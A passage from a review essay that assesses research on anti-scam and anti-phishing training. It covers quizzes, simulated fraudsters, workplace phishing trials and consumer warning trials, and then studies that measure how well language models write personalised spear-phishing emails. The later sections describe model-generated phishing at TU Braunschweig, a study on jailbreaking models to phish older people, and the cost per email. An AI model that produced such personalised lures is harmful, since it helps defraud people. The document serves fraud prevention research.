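| Control | 9.28 | 1.35 | 10.63 | 24.91 | 16.82 | 41.73 |
| Advice | 11.22 | −2.30 | 8.92 | 27.05 | 14.13 | 41.18 |
| Quiz and advice | 10.11 | 0.26 | 10.37 | 26.88 | 15.70 | 42.58 |
| Quiz only | 6.84 | 0.96 | 7.80 | 26.03 | 15.86 | 41.89 |

According to the abstract, combining the quiz with advice increased scam recognition by 8%. On the near-transfer test, however, the group given both scored less than one point above the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference on this test was between the advice group and the quiz group, and the quiz group had scored below the control group.

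On the test of far transfer, which used unfamiliar scams, both groups that gave advice scored about two points higher than the control group, and these differences remained significant after the correction. However, the scores did not meet the assumptions of the main analysis, and a rank-based check without those assumptions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The control group scored almost 25 out of 28, which left little room for improvement.

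Hoffman and colleagues stress that no group did significantly worse on genuine messages, but this is weak reassurance when the groups averaged fewer than 40 people. The advice group scored 3.65 points lower than the control group on genuine chats, almost twice its gain on scams. The totals in the table roughly measure overall judgement. On the near-transfer test, every trained group had a lower total than the control group, and on the far-transfer test, all four groups were within 1.5 points of each other. The combined version seems the most likely to have made people warier of scams with little loss of accuracy on genuine messages, but this experiment was too small to establish that.

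The quiz group's results suggest that trainees' opinions of their training are an unreliable measure of how well it works. The group did worst on the near-transfer scams, yet it reported the largest average rise in confidence and rated its training as more effective than the control group rated its own. Similarly, McGuire's "paper tiger" students felt surest of their beliefs just before an attack greatly weakened those beliefs.

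In 57% of their advice, trainees told the grandmother to verify the story in some way, and in 18.5% they told her to refuse something. Some of the checks were much better than others. One trainee suggested asking for the name of the family pet, which a fraudster could find on social media. Another suggested calling Mark's father, which would work however much the fraudster knew.

### Older adults in three roles

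*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared giving advice with being the target of a scam. The researchers recruited 144 people aged 50 or over through a community centre in China. Everyone first read about typical signs of investment and health fraud, with examples and advice. The control group stopped there. "Experiencers" then chatted with a simulated scammer, "helpers" tried to talk a simulated victim out of a fraud, and "observers" read the record of a fraudulent chat.

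In the test, participants read a new fraudulent conversation and picked out the signs it contained from a list of six. Their F1 score was twice the number of correct picks divided by the number of picks plus the number of signs present. A perfect answer scores 1, but someone who ticked all six boxes when three signs were present would still get 0.67. Helpers and experiencers scored higher than the control group, but observers did not reliably do so. Helpers also scored higher than observers.

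Deng and colleagues deliberately left genuine conversations out of the test because they wanted to know whether people could identify particular signs. That aim is reasonable, but without genuine conversations the experiment cannot show whether people became better at telling fraud from honest dealing. The test also covered the same signs as the lesson. Since the control group had only the reading, some of the helpers' advantage may come from extra time spent on the same material.

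The simulated victim described all three planned signs in 90% of the helpers' conversations, whereas all three came up in 35% of the experiencers' conversations. In 42 of their 66 conversations, the experiencers lost interest or broke off before the scammer had used all its tactics, so they got an incomplete lesson in recognising the signs. The test gave no credit for breaking off early, although a fraud-prevention programme would want people to do that with a real fraudster.

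About a month later, 84 of the participants returned to be tested on new cases built around the same signs. The groups no longer differed. Scores in the trained groups had stayed about the same, and the control group's had risen slightly but not significantly. Only 17 experiencers and 19 controls remained, so the result cannot show whether the advantage had disappeared or the experiment had become too small to detect it.

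### A voice on the line

The most lifelike of these simulations also has the clearest evidence of a small effect. In *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 391 Chinese undergraduates talked or typed to a simulated fraudster with a face and a synthetic voice. Each student faced one of ten common types of fraud, including police impersonation, romance scams and fake investments. The fraudster adapted to the student's replies and applied pressure when the student hesitated. Afterwards, the system explained the tactics and asked the student to reflect on their decisions. Another 455 students read material from China's Ministry of Public Security, including a real case.

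The students who had faced the fraudster scored 0.86 points higher on an eight-question test of fraud awareness, where the average score was around 35. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026) but was only 0.15 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the simulation did better than about 56% of those who had only read. The difference was not significant for any of the ten types of fraud on its own.

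The comparison was demanding because official reading material also teaches people about fraud, and 92% of the students had already had some anti-fraud education, which left less room for improvement. But Yuan and colleagues point out that their test mostly measures knowledge, and they propose later studies with delayed tests and new kinds of attack. The students' opinions were much more favourable than their scores. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 4.48 for statements that the simulation was better than traditional education and 4.34 for statements about their own ability to detect fraud.

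### Adaptive lessons, fixed tests

These conversational systems come closest to the fraud that language models make possible, because the simulated fraudster reacts to what people say. The tests afterwards used screenshots, written situations, finished conversations or multiple-choice questions, none of which adapt to a person's responses. They therefore couldn't measure whether trainees had learned to withstand a fraudster who tries a second approach when the first one fails.

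Personal details were missing from the training as well. Hoffman and colleagues considered making the trainee the target of the scam but decided against it, partly because the simulated scammer would have had no real information about the person. Yuan and colleagues ruled out real personal information, so even when their fraudster posed as an acquaintance, the names and relationships were fictional. There are good ethical reasons for this, since few people would want a training company to collect facts about their family to deceive them. But as a result, none of these conversational lessons prepared anyone for a fraudster who knows their employer, bank and daughter's name.

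In a UCLA study, people judged emails more accurately when they found them personally relevant, although Alberts and colleagues had expected relevance to make people less careful. They suggest that people know what genuine messages from their own bank or shops look like, and that participants who expected scams may have looked harder at emails that concerned them. This offers little reassurance about AI-personalised fraud, because the same set of emails went to many people and was relevant to some only by chance. A fraudster who tailors a message can choose the details that make it look familiar.

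### What a judgement test leaves out

Asking people to label messages "scam" or "not scam" warns them to expect scams, even if they are in the control group and have just spent eight minutes playing a dinosaur game. The difference between the groups therefore shows how much a lesson helps people who are already looking for fraud, not whether it would make anyone start looking on a busy day. A lesson that mainly reminds people that scams exist could help more in daily life than its test score suggests, while one that teaches a careful checking routine could help less if people never think to start it.

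Test conditions also remove pressure, because participants have one task and nobody hurries them. Robb told AARP that people are especially vulnerable when they have too much information to deal with, because "we're just automating our way through certain things". The ImmuniFraug study tested participants with eight multiple-choice questions after a simulated conversation. One participant, a computer science student, said that with a multiple-choice question "I'd instantly know which option is correct", but that he found it hard to decide quickly in the conversation.

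Finally, wrong answers have no financial consequences in these experiments. Hoffman and colleagues paid $7 for 35 minutes' work, and the UCLA students received course credit, but nobody lost savings by trusting a scam or missed a refund by rejecting a genuine offer. This can make people look more careful than they are, because it is easy to refuse an imaginary payment. It can also make them look more gullible. Another student in the ImmuniFraug study kept talking to the fraudster because she was curious what it would say next, and remarked that in real life she would just hang up. Test scores therefore cannot be converted into money saved. Employers who send imitation phishing emails to unsuspecting staff at least remove the advance warning, and can record what people do when they think the message is real.

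## Field trials in which people did not know they were being tested

In a covert field trial, an employer sends staff imitation phishing messages among their ordinary email, or a researcher makes mock scam calls to people at home. Training has looked much less effective in workplace trials than in judgement tests. The few trials with consumers are more encouraging, and one directly tested whether a warning about one scam helps people resist another.

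### Ten lures at UC San Diego Health

The most informative workplace trial ran for eight months in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 19,789 full-time employees, from nurses to finance staff, responded to one imitation phishing email a month.

The medical centre had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four, a click led to a lesson. One group got a page of general tips, and another got a question-and-answer exercise about a sample email. The remaining two got versions of these based on the email whose link the employee had just clicked. Each sequence of lures (the stories used to get people to click) went to some people in every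 group, so a convincing lure affected trained and untrained employees alike.

The table shows how many recipients clicked on eight of the ten lures. The figure for trained employees is the average of the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group | Trained employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
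| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Averaged over all ten lures, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time and the four training groups between 11.9% and 12.2%. The gap of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between lures. Across all employees, the click rate ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook notice to 30.8% for the vacation policy. A fraudster who switched from the least effective lure to the most effective could therefore raise the click rate by 29 percentage points, about seventeen times the reduction from training.

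The two least successful emails claimed there was a problem with an account, which is the classic phishing story. The two most successful imitated dull notices about holidays and clothing that employees might well expect from their human resources department. Teaching people to look for threats and urgency offers little help against such emails. With a language model, a scammer can easily write the dull notice that each person is expecting.

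UC San Diego Health did not record whether trained employees also ignored more genuine emails, so they may have clicked less because they were more suspicious of all emails rather than better at recognising scams. The trial also did not measure whether people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password.

Employees also had to take an annual security course, with videos and quizzes mostly about phishing and similar deceptions. Because they had joined the medical centre at different times, in any month some had just finished the course and others had taken it more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long ago employees had taken the course and how likely they were to click. Even those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This makes gradual forgetting an unlikely explanation for the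 result, although earlier research had found that scores on security quizzes return to their old level within a few months. Since every employee had to take the course, the comparison cannot exclude a small lasting benefit that all of them shared.

### Ten seconds on the page

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once and 26% at least twice, and one person had fallen for every email. Hundreds of people avoided seven lures and clicked on the eighth. This is a problem for embedded training, which uses clicks to identify who needs a lesson. In a typical exercise, about 90% of the staff did not click and so received no lesson, although many of them would fall for a later lure.

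Employees who did reach a lesson completed it in only 24% of sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, though software that blocks the page's timer may account for some of these. People completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to be why they left. They had been in the middle of their work and had clicked expecting something other than a phishing lesson.

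The trial's most hopeful result is that, among employees who received an interactive lesson, those who had completed one were about 19% less likely to click on later lures than those who had not. But completion was not randomly assigned. People patient enough to answer every question about a fake email may also read real emails more carefully, and so might have clicked less often even without the lesson.

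Ho and colleagues considered whether careful people are both more likely to finish lessons and less likely to click, and found some evidence against this explanation. If it were right, employees who finished the static pages should also have clicked less, but each additional static page completed went with about 18% higher odds of clicking later. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same sort of people finish both formats. Employees only had to press a button at the bottom to complete a static page, whereas they had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, which is a better test of patience.

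Random assignment avoids this problem because it put similar people into every group. Compared this way, interactive lessons had almost no advantage. Over the ten lures, the two interactive groups clicked 12.0% of the time on average and the two static groups 12.1%. But so few people finished the lessons that a benefit limited to them would barely change a group's average. The trial also doesn't show whether interactive lessons would help the people who now close them.

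The completion figures help explain the gap of 1.7 points. The nearly 16,000 employees in the training groups clicked 15,332 times and completed about 3,700 lessons. Even if a different person had completed each lesson, fewer than a quarter of the employees would have finished one by the end of the trial. If finishing a lesson cut a person's later clicks by 19%, the group average would have fallen by less than one point. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from people who saw that they had failed a phishing test and closed the page.

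### A lesson that appeared to backfire

An earlier and longer trial had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months while the company sent them imitation phishing emails during their normal work. Some of those who fell for one saw a page that explained the mistake, pointed out the clues in the email, and offered a video and quizzes, but they did not have to read it. Employees assigned to this training went on to fall for more of the imitation emails than employees who received no training.

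Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security. An employee who clicks a bad link and lands on a friendly page from the company could conclude that the company's systems catch such links. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

The UC San Diego result points the other way, and a smaller randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues describe, found no significant difference after three rounds of emails. Together, one small benefit, one null result and one apparent harm suggest that a voluntary page has almost no effect, though details of the page or the company may make it slightly helpful or harmful. They are not enough to show that training makes people more vulnerable.

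Lain and a partly different team then tested which part of embedded training has any effect. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), 4,554 employees of a partner company received three imitation phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who failed got training material, and others got only a warning of consequences if they failed again. The trained group improved more than employees who received neither, but no more than those who were only warned, which suggests that the content of the lesson did not matter.

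Interviews with 25 employees supported this. Even those who fell for the emails most readily said they learned nothing new from the material, and many had no time to read it. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fail these tests more through inattention than ignorance, and that the training works as a periodic reminder. Sending the material a day later worked as well as showing it immediately, which is evidence against the idea that people must be taught right after they make a mistake. Rewards for reporting suspicious emails brought no visible benefit. Mandatory training did not significantly help the most susceptible employees either.

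In inoculation theory, a reminder is forewarning without much refutation. It is cheap and does not depend on the story in the next scam email. But the 2024 trial lasted only six weeks, and it is hard to know how long employees stay alert after a reminder, or how many reminders they can get before they stop noticing them.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) reproduced the earlier finding that training was ineffective, with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. They graded their lures on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Phish Scale, which rates how hard an email is to detect based on the number of visible clues and how closely the email resembles the recipient's ordinary work. The study matters mainly because it extends the result to another industry and gives later researchers a common scale for the difficulty of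 lures. Without such a scale, a weak lesson tested on easy emails can look better than a good one tested on hard emails.

### Why earlier studies looked better

Until about ten years ago, most published studies of phishing training reported that it worked. Many were small. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* lists a successful test of embedded training with 36 people and a successful training game with 40. Many also took place in laboratories, where volunteers had agreed to spend time on the lesson. In one such study, according to Ho and colleagues, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas few employees at UC San Diego Health spent even one minute on theirs.

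Studies inside real organisations often had a different weakness, the lack of a control group. Researchers counted how many employees clicked before training and again some months later, and credited the training with the difference. Suppose UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation policy email in January and the login email in June. Clicks would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, and the training would have appeared to work even if nobody had read it.

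Embedded training is also hard to evaluate because only people who click receive the lesson. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 staff of a US research university between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson. After clicking on one email, employees clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with about 9% after an email they had not clicked on. This gap mostly reflects the difference between people who often click and people who seldom do, so it does not show that the lesson doubles the risk.

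Comparing employees only with themselves, the obvious remedy, creates the opposite bias. If an employee receives ten emails and clicks on two at random, learning nothing from either lesson, each click leaves only one other click among the remaining nine emails. The chance of a click on the next email is therefore one in nine on average. Each ignored email leaves two clicks among the other nine, so the chance after it is two in nine. The employee seems half as likely to click after a lesson only because the record is short. When Hydari and colleagues ran this kind of analysis, a click and its lesson appeared to lower the chance of clicking next time by almost nine percentage points, a figure they reject as an artefact.

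Statistical models that account for lasting differences between people, and for how earlier clicks determine who gets trained, estimate that a click and its lesson increased later clicking by between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Most repeat clicking therefore reflects who the employees are and what their jobs demand. The models depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. They also cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson.

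The same records contain some evidence about transfer. Hydari and colleagues listed the persuasive cues in each email, such as authority, urgency or an appeal to money, and measured how many cues successive emails shared. Clicking on one email raised an employee's chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points if the two shared no cues, and by about 11 if their cues were identical. Employees saw a lesson about the first email after clicking on it, but those who were vulnerable to a cue such as urgency seem to have remained so.

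The design of the lesson may matter. The tendency to click again almost disappeared after pages that dealt with emotion or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly stronger after pages that marked up the clues in the email. This fits the results from UC San Diego Health, where marking up the actual email had no clear advantage over general tips. But there were only 17 campaigns, each with one lure and one page, so differences between the emails may explain the result. The finding is worth testing in a randomised trial.

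### Reporting as a second outcome

Reports of suspicious emails matter to an employer as well as clicks. In their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a reporting button, and people kept using it throughout. Their reports came so quickly that the company could have detected a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch. One employee's report can then protect thousands of others who might miss the scam, so encouraging reporting may be more useful than trying to prevent every click.

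Training might increase reporting even if it does little to reduce clicks. In their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave a more positive account than in their later paper. They said that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with a control group. But few people report anything. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the imitation emails, so a 37% increase would mean about two more reports for every hundred emails.

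When a fraudster sends the same email to a whole company, the first report can lead to its removal from every inbox. If a language model has written a different email for each person, a report of one is less help in finding the others, although they may still share a link or a sender.

### Staged scams by telephone

Consumers have no employer to test them, so researchers have had to stage the scams themselves. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues tested how people respond without prior training. In late 2021, they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of almost 86, posing as an invented agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. They used letters, emails and up to two phone calls to tell recipients about suspicious activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

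Of the 644 participants, 441 neither answered the calls nor rang the agency. Another 97 spoke to the caller but were sceptical and gave no personal information. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information. About 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 16.4% figure understates how persuasive the call was, since more than two-thirds of the participants never heard it, mostly because they did not pick up the telephone. Among the 203 who spoke to the agent, 52% engaged without scepticism. However, this category was broad and included people who merely confirmed that they had not changed their account or address. Yu and colleagues think that a real fraudster, using a real agency's name, would succeed more often than they did.

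At that baseline, a trial would need more than 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lesson that lowered the rate of unsceptical engagement by a tenth, from 16.4% to about 14.8%. No trial using a staged telephone scam has come near that size. The consumer trials can detect large effects, but would miss one as small as the effect at UC San Diego Health.

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) used a staged telephone scam to test two kinds of warning. Their participants were 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as past fraud victims. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, note that Scheibe's team selected them without asking for their consent, which would have revealed the test. Volunteers from an AARP call centre telephoned each participant. They warned some about the type of scam they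 would later face, warned others about a different type, and talked with the control group about television.

Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang participants and said that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that the caller's company would charge $279 to help them apply. The assistant asked them only to agree to receive a package with information and an invoice, not to pay during the call. The researchers classified each answer as unequivocal acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal or unequivocal refusal.

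According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, both warnings reduced unequivocal acceptance. People who had heard about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while those who had heard about a different scam were more likely to accept with some scepticism.

The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but no longer did after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks. This result is the most direct evidence of cross-protection against fraud from a test of behaviour, and it resembles McGuire's early finding that students could resist arguments their lesson had left out.

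Surprisingly, the less relevant warning lasted longer. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee set up under the US consumer protection agency, treats the result as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. Someone who remembers only that "a caller with good news may be lying" can apply that to many scams. But both groups presumably heard a similar general message, so people in the same-scam group should also have remembered the gist. The result could also be due to chance, because three kinds of call and two delays divide 895 people into six groups of about 150, and a difference between such small groups can easily fail to appear in a second experiment.

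The benefit of the different-scam warning was also modest, because people who accepted sceptically had still accepted. In a real fraud, the package would arrive with an invoice and probably another call. Their scepticism might lead them to ask a relative about it, or the next caller might talk them out of their doubts, but the experiment ended before either could happen. Both the warnings and the test came by telephone, so the result does not show that a warning call would help anyone with an email or a text message.

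AARP had tried a similar method a decade earlier, in a study that Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) describe in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* Volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Those who heard a warning were significantly less likely to fall for a fraudulent sales pitch within the next five days. How the volunteers presented the advice seems to have mattered. The FTC committee reports that people who made their own plan for getting off the telephone resisted the later pitch better, while those told to picture a caller as a man in a black ski mask did not.

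### Warnings tested against real fraud

Two studies tracked how people responded to real fraudsters rather than staged scams. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with the Postal Inspection Service on a randomised trial with 2,253 people who had already lost money to mail fraud. Some received a series of mailings written to address the weaknesses that lead victims to respond and to encourage them to resist and report scams. Over the next four months, recipients were five percentage points less likely than the others to respond to another mail scam.

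That is about three times the gap at UC San Diego Health, and the outcome was how people responded to actual fraud. Because the fraudsters wrote the letters, the campaign could not have prepared people for the exact test. The statistical evidence is only moderate (p = 0.029), and repeat victims of mail fraud are unusual and may have more room for improvement than most people. Still, the result suggests that a warning can affect what people do months later if it is repeated and written for a group with a known problem.

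Jensen and colleagues studied a much lighter intervention. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking portal. It warned of criminals who phone and claim to be from the tax authorities or the police, and told customers to hang up if anyone asked for the code to their national login. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 customers who became victims in the six months before or after the message with a sample of 1,200 others, using the age limit to separate those who should have received the warning from those who should not.

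There was no sign that the warning in the bank's online portal reduced fraud. It described the main danger accurately, since the fraudster had obtained the victim's credentials by telephone in 149 of the 247 cases. The study could have missed a small benefit because there were so few victims and because some customers on each side of the age limit received the wrong treatment. But the most likely problem is that a message in a banking portal is easy to ignore, and a customer who did read it might not remember it when the telephone rang. An anti-fraud expert at the bank also pointed out that it was odd for the bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

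A smaller experiment by Bullée and colleagues, which the FTC committee also describes, had a similar outcome. People who received a leaflet about technical support scams were no better at resisting a staged scam call two weeks later than people who did not. The leaflet group had also been given an identity card holder with a warning printed on it, but more than half still complied when the caller asked them to enter a number from the back of the card.

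### Poor lessons or absent pupils

These results could mean either that training does not work or that hardly anyone has taken it. In the second case, the workplace trials tested how well the lesson was delivered rather than whether it helps people who take it.

The case for blaming delivery is strong. At UC San Diego Health, staff saw a lesson only if they clicked, and they left three in four lessons unfinished. The Danish bank did not know who had read its message. In the studies by Scheibe and AARP, by contrast, volunteers talked to people one to one, and the participants were measurably harder to fool afterwards. Laboratory studies in which people sit through the whole lesson also tend to report gains, though their tests are easier.

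Poor delivery cannot fully explain the weak results. The annual course at UC San Diego Health was compulsory, and 84% of employees were up to date with it in an average month, but having taken it recently made no difference. Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit when the company required its most susceptible employees to complete the training. Employees who voluntarily finished a static training page clicked no less often afterwards. People can click through a compulsory video while answering email, but these employees at least had the lesson in front of them. Training that works only on willing and attentive employees is of limited use in an office.

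For workplace email, both explanations seem partly right. Few employees take the lesson, and it would probably help them little if they did, because it usually teaches facts to people whose main problem is that they are busy. The small remaining benefit looks like the effect of a reminder. For consumers, the evidence is better that a warning can work when someone delivers it personally or repeats it, but this evidence comes from a few trials with past victims and people already on fraudsters' lists.

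A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some employees paid time to work through an interactive lesson with an instructor and others the same time for a lesson on something else, then sending both groups imitation scams over the following months. Everyone in the first group would have received the training, so comparing the two groups' later clicks would measure its effect. The trial should also count the genuine messages that people ignore or report.

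## How much AI personalisation adds to phishing emails

The employees in those trials received emails from a small stock of ready-made texts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) is the largest measurement of how much more often people click when a language model tailors each email to its recipient. It covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues report that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. Among comparable recipients it somewhat less than doubled the rate, but at about three cents an email, even that increase is cheap for a fraudster.

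### The trial at TU Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each employee's work email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small language models condensed the results into a profile of each person and wrote an email based on it, usually a conference invitation, a seminar announcement or a proposal to work together. The team sent these emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote to another 100, chosen at random, using the same invented senders and spending at most seven minutes on each person.

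Everyone else got one of two generic emails. One, written by a person, imitated a password-reset notice from the university's file-sharing service. The other, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, invited people to take a survey about communication within the university. All the emails bypassed the spam filter, so the trial measured only how people reacted. When the team tested the filter on 3,949 emails, it flagged only one, so it would have made little difference.

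Of the emails delivered, recipients clicked on 10.4% of those that a model had personalised, 24.2% of those that the researcher had personalised, 3.7% of the model's generic emails and 4.1% of the human-written generic ones. They clicked on 10.0% of all the model-personalised emails sent.

### Comparing like with like

The reported ratio depends on which of these figures are compared. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the study's lead author works, gives "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74, which matches the figure for all personalised emails together, including the much more successful ones written by the human researcher.

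A more serious problem is that different kinds of people received the two kinds of email. Personalised emails could go only to people with public information about them, but about 85% of the generic emails delivered went to people without any. People without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails they received, while people with it clicked on 5.9%. Some of those without it may seldom read their work email or may have left the university. More of the emails to them failed to arrive, which suggests some addresses were out of use.

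Czybik and colleagues anticipated this. They divided the people with public information into three groups by profile length and sent generic emails to 200 randomly chosen people in each group. The table shows clicks as a share of emails delivered, using results from the paper's appendix.

| Recipients | Personalised by a model | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
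| Medium profile | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Long profile | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All with public information | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| No public information | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people who had public information available about them, the click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times the rate for the two generic emails combined. Only 32 people in this comparison clicked on a generic email, so the ratio is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval of about 1.25 to 2.5 rules out a tripling. The ratio falls to 1.5 when personalised emails are compared with the model's generic email alone, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.065) on the type of test the team used. Personalisation brought between four and five more clicks per hundred emails.

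Even this comparison measures more than personalisation, because the emails were about different things. At UC San Diego Health, the choice of story alone changed click rates by far more than four or five points, so a generic email about holidays might have drawn more clicks than any of the model's personalised ones in Braunschweig. There was only one generic text by a person and one by a model, so nobody can tell whether they were typical. A cleaner trial would send everyone the same conference invitation and add personal details for a randomly chosen half.

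### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

The trial's strangest result is that personalisation had almost no effect on the people the models had the most information about. People with long profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails and 5.5% of the generic ones, while people with short profiles clicked on 12.7% and 5.5%.

Czybik and colleagues think the models used long profiles badly, paraphrasing the facts and departing from them, whereas a short profile forced them to stick to the few facts it contained. Their word counts only modestly support this explanation. In a typical email to someone with a long profile, 17% of the profile's words reappeared, compared with 18% for the other two groups. The recipients may also have differed, since people who appear on many web pages may be senior academics who get invitations from unknown conferences every week and delete them by habit. A long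 profile also isn't necessarily accurate, because the models sometimes merged people with similar names.

The researcher's emails show that public facts can be used far more effectively than these models used them. The comparison is fair because the researcher's 100 recipients were chosen at random from the same pool of people with public information. Of the 99 who received an email, 24 clicked. The true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 10.4%. Seven minutes' work by one person is a useful benchmark, but a better model could search for longer and write more convincingly. There is therefore no obvious reason to treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do.

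### Why the trial cannot show whether training helped

A week before the first phishing emails, the university sent all employees links to training material. It warned them that an exercise was coming, without giving exact dates, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. An earlier field experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite found more clicks among people who had no such briefing, so the click rates would probably have been higher without the warning.

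We cannot tell from the published figures whether the training material worked, because every employee received it and there is no untrained group to compare with. Training might have halved the clicks on generic emails without affecting clicks on personalised ones, halved both, or changed neither.

Czybik and colleagues nevertheless suggest that awareness training seems to work against generic phishing but that personalised emails may get around it. They compare their results with two exercises at the same university in 2024. In one, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on a fake Outlook password notice. In the other, 7.0% of non-academic staff clicked on a fake password notice for the conferencing service Webex. The later rates of 3.7% and 4.1% look like an improvement.

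But both the emails and the recipients were different. Czybik and colleagues also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons for the decline. Among people with public information, the later rates were 6.8% and 4.9%, similar to those of 2024. It is unknown how many of the 2024 recipients had public information, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed, but it leaves little reason to credit training with an improvement. The randomised workplace trials, which did have untrained groups, found little or no benefit from embedded training.

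Czybik and colleagues also recommend teaching employees about personalised phishing. This is sensible advice, but their trial did not test it.

### A smaller trial in which models matched experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that seems at first to contradict the one from Braunschweig. They divided 101 people, mostly university students and staff, into four groups and sent each person one email. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people could correct the AI system's work before sending.

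However, the "human expert" email was not comparable with the researcher's work in Braunschweig. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), explains that everyone in that group received the same invitation to join research projects open to students from any field, whereas the AI system looked up each person's interests, projects and colleagues. One well-chosen general email therefore achieved the same rate as about 25 individually researched ones, so researching each person brought no visible advantage.

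The control email was old spam that the team had toned down until email programs accepted it. The jump from 12% to 54% therefore mainly shows that a plausible opportunity attracts more students than reworked spam. Personal details may also have contributed. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the two AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

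The groups were also too small to show that the system was as good as the experts. Its true click rate could plausibly have been nearly 28 percentage points higher or lower than theirs. The experiment does show that automated emails can persuade a large share of willing recipients, and that by 2024 a human editor no longer added much.

The recipients were easier to persuade than most. They had answered flyers and emails offering $5 and expected "targeted marketing emails", with no mention of phishing. They had also told the team where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the system find the right person. By contrast, the employees in Braunschweig had just been told to look out for phishing. These differences, together with better models, could account for a click rate five times as high, so the 54% is a poor guide to click rates in ordinary inboxes.

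Two members of the team later tested older people in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

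The study had no comparison group, so the 11% figure does not show whether the AI-written emails worked better than ordinary phishing, or whether older people are more vulnerable than younger ones. The emails came from templates for older people in general, which makes them weak evidence about personalisation. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual.

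### What a personalised email costs

In Braunschweig, 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or three cents each, and most of that went on renting a graphics processor. The models took about 45 seconds per email. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for commercial models, and estimated another cent for internet domains to send from. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took them an average of 34 minutes per person.

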